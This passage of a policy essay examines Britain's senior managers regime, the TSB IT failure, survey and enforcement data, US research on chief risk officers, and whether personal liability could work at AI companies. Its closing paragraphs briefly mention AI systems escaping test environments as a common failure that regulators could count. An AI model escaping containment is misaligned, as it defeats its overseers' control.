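It did much less to prevent the failure. Abarca had been personally answerable for two years by then, and TSB also had risk staff, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. In January 2018 the risk staff warned that an April migration would probably depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to limit the danger. The decision to migrate then went through several committees and the board, but Abarca was fined only for his supervision of SABIS.

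### How the regulator judged its own regime

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA reviewed its data, interviewed managers and advisers, and surveyed its own supervisors. It also sent a questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% saw an improvement in their own work and that of their immediate colleagues. About 70% of the supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

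The main problem with the survey is that regulated firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, and the senior managers who answered were in charge of implementing them. The PRA itself advised caution for the first of these reasons. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. This is a smaller problem, because a random sample of 120 would give a margin of error of about four points on a figure of 94%.

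The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason to be polite, so this is better evidence of a modest improvement, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the mix of firms changed over the years.

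There has been little enforcement. Between January 2016 and the end of 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned conduct under older rules. Banks and insurers must report when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years they reported 16 cases involving senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, over his attempt to identify a whistleblower. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* overlooks at least that case when it describes Abarca's fine as the first the law firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime.

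A low number of enforcement cases is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the threat of a fine makes managers careful or that the regulator rarely looks. The PRA argues that it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. When it tells a bank to fix something, it asks which senior manager is "on the hook" and what will happen if the work is not done. This use probably matters more than the fines, but it requires a regulator in regular contact with the company.

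### Paperwork, recruitment and the reforms of 2026

Critics of the regime say it makes managers document their decisions to protect themselves. *SMCR*, an article by the banks' trade body UK Finance about a survey of its members, reports complaints that the rules were too complex and had shifted attention from a firm's culture to recording decisions. Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the industry had become more averse to risk, and some blamed unclear expectations about documents.

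Some of this paperwork is justified, since nobody can trace a decision without a record. TSB's 972 pages show how paperwork can go wrong. The bank had a grid of assurance questions, a data room full of evidence and a signed statement from each executive, but the directors' papers left out the most important letter. A shorter file with that letter and the list of unfinished tests would have served the directors better. However, 93% of firms said they still made decisions at the right level of seniority, so there is little sign that nervous managers were passing every choice upwards.

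The fear that personal liability would scare off candidates has less support. In the survey, 83% of firms reported that the regime had not made it harder to fill senior posts. A few struggled to find heads of operations and chief risk officers, and some found it hard to recruit from IT and digital services, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere. AI companies would be recruiting people with the same skills. The PRA had no figures on people who never applied, so it could not say whether the regime had deterred outsiders.

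The government has since agreed with the critics on cost. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed lightening the burden without lowering standards. The regulators made a first set of changes in April 2026, which affect statements of responsibilities, maps, references and the rule on temporary cover, among other things, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and both regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden, and that the rest of the reduction depends on new legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that this legislation would take the certification of less senior staff, including the yearly check, out of statute and let the regulators design something lighter. A named senior manager would still answer for each important duty.

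### Do banks with strong risk officers lose less?

The British evidence is mostly about what people think of the regime. The best-known study of losses is American. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) examined 72 listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

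They read each company's filings from 1994 to 2009 and scored its risk management on six items:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
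- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the companies

The researchers combined the six items into one index using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It gives more weight to items that tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights. They used pay as a rough measure of standing, assuming that colleagues find it harder to ignore an officer who earns nearly as much as they do.

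The study's main measure of danger is "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which is about 12 or 13 days a year. The average was 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower in comparisons between companies, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each company with itself over time. For a company with average tail risk, that would mean a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

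Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once the researchers controlled more fully for company size.

All this could happen without the risk officer having any effect. A bank's caution may lead it both to take fewer risks and to appoint a strong officer. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's own tests adds to this concern. The companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it more than others did, which looks like a lasting difference in culture.

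Comparing each company with itself over time removes differences that stay constant, such as a permanently cautious culture. It does not account for a bank that becomes more cautious one year and both cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer. To separate the effect of risk management from the bank's own change in caution, the researchers predicted each company's index after 2000 from the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size. A higher predicted index was associated with lower risk. Another test, which took account of each company's past risk, gave the same result.

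The first of these tests works only if similar companies' actions affected a bank's later losses solely through the bank's own risk management. That is debatable, because banks of similar size face the same new laws and markets. The prediction was also a little weak in the long-run version of the test, scoring 9.2 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in caution cannot explain the whole effect, and they think both explanations are partly true.

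They also tested parts of the index separately. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight had a clear effect on tail risk on its own. The study is therefore weak support for any single reform, such as paying the risk officer more.

### What happened when the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment because it forced some American banks to appoint risk officers. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to change with large banks that already complied. If the new committees and officers reduced risk, risk should have fallen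 more at the banks that had to change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar ones just below it.

The researchers found no benefit. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the final version of their study, which uses data from 2005 to 2018. Of 120 ways of running the analysis, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise and 83% no significant change. Even if the requirement had no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold would show a significant fall about 2.5% of the time. The result is firmer for committees than for officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion line used in the comparison for officers.

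*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, covered 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those which appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives. The study suggests that derivatives appealed to the officers because they wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, and that the appointment itself may have made other managers feel free to take chances. The study did not measure the banks' losses, so it does not show that appointing risk officers left them worse off.

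Balasubramanyan and colleagues also review two smaller findings. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters concluded in 2015 that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily were largely symbolic.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli counted some chief credit and compliance officers as risk officers, so every company in their sample had one by 2008. The companies differed in the officer's rank and pay and in the board committee's work. The Dodd-Frank study instead tested whether simply having the post or the committee helps. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than either.

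Strong risk officers may be linked to low losses mainly because cautious banks appoint them. If so, forcing other banks to do the same would achieve little. To settle this, researchers would need to study a law that forced banks to give their risk officers more power. None of these studies had such a law to examine, so the better evidence on cause and effect is about the weaker reform.

### Personal liability in AI companies

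Lawmakers have borrowed parts of the banking model for AI. The European code's standard arrangement includes a chief risk officer separate from the business, but the AI Act's fines fall on the company, as do the penalties in California and New York. Anthropic voluntarily names a Responsible Scaling Officer, and no regulator approves the appointment.

The original version of SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, went furthest towards personal liability. It would have required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Legislators removed the criminal penalty before passing the bill.

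A British-style rule would go further than any of these. A company would have to make an executive responsible for each dangerous activity, including routine ones such as keeping test environments off the internet. A regulator could then fine that executive for careless supervision, even if she had not lied. The PRA sets fines as a percentage of everything a person earns from the job, which would work well for highly paid staff but less well for founders, whose wealth is mostly in shares they already own.

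The statistics on bank losses are harder to apply to AI. Every bank has bad trading days, so researchers could compare thousands of them. Suppose that five AI companies each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that strong risk officers would halve it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be 37% without such officers (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 61% with them (0.995¹⁰⁰). Twenty years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the officers had helped. Even for banks, the studies are better evidence about ordinary bad days, such as a 4% fall in a bank's share price, than about collapse.

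Bank losses hurt shareholders first, so directors have reason to want a strong risk officer. At an AI company, a risk officer who protects shareholders well could still entirely miss harm to outsiders.

Fines can also come too late. The PRA fined Abarca five years after the migration, which was tolerable because TSB had recovered, but a fine five years after a catastrophe would be pointless. An AI regulator would therefore need to act on careless supervision before it caused serious harm. Escapes from test environments would be the obvious place to start, since they are much more common than catastrophes. Researchers could also use counts of escapes for a study like those on banks, but somebody outside the companies would have to do the counting. Otherwise the company that looked hardest for escapes would appear the most dangerous.
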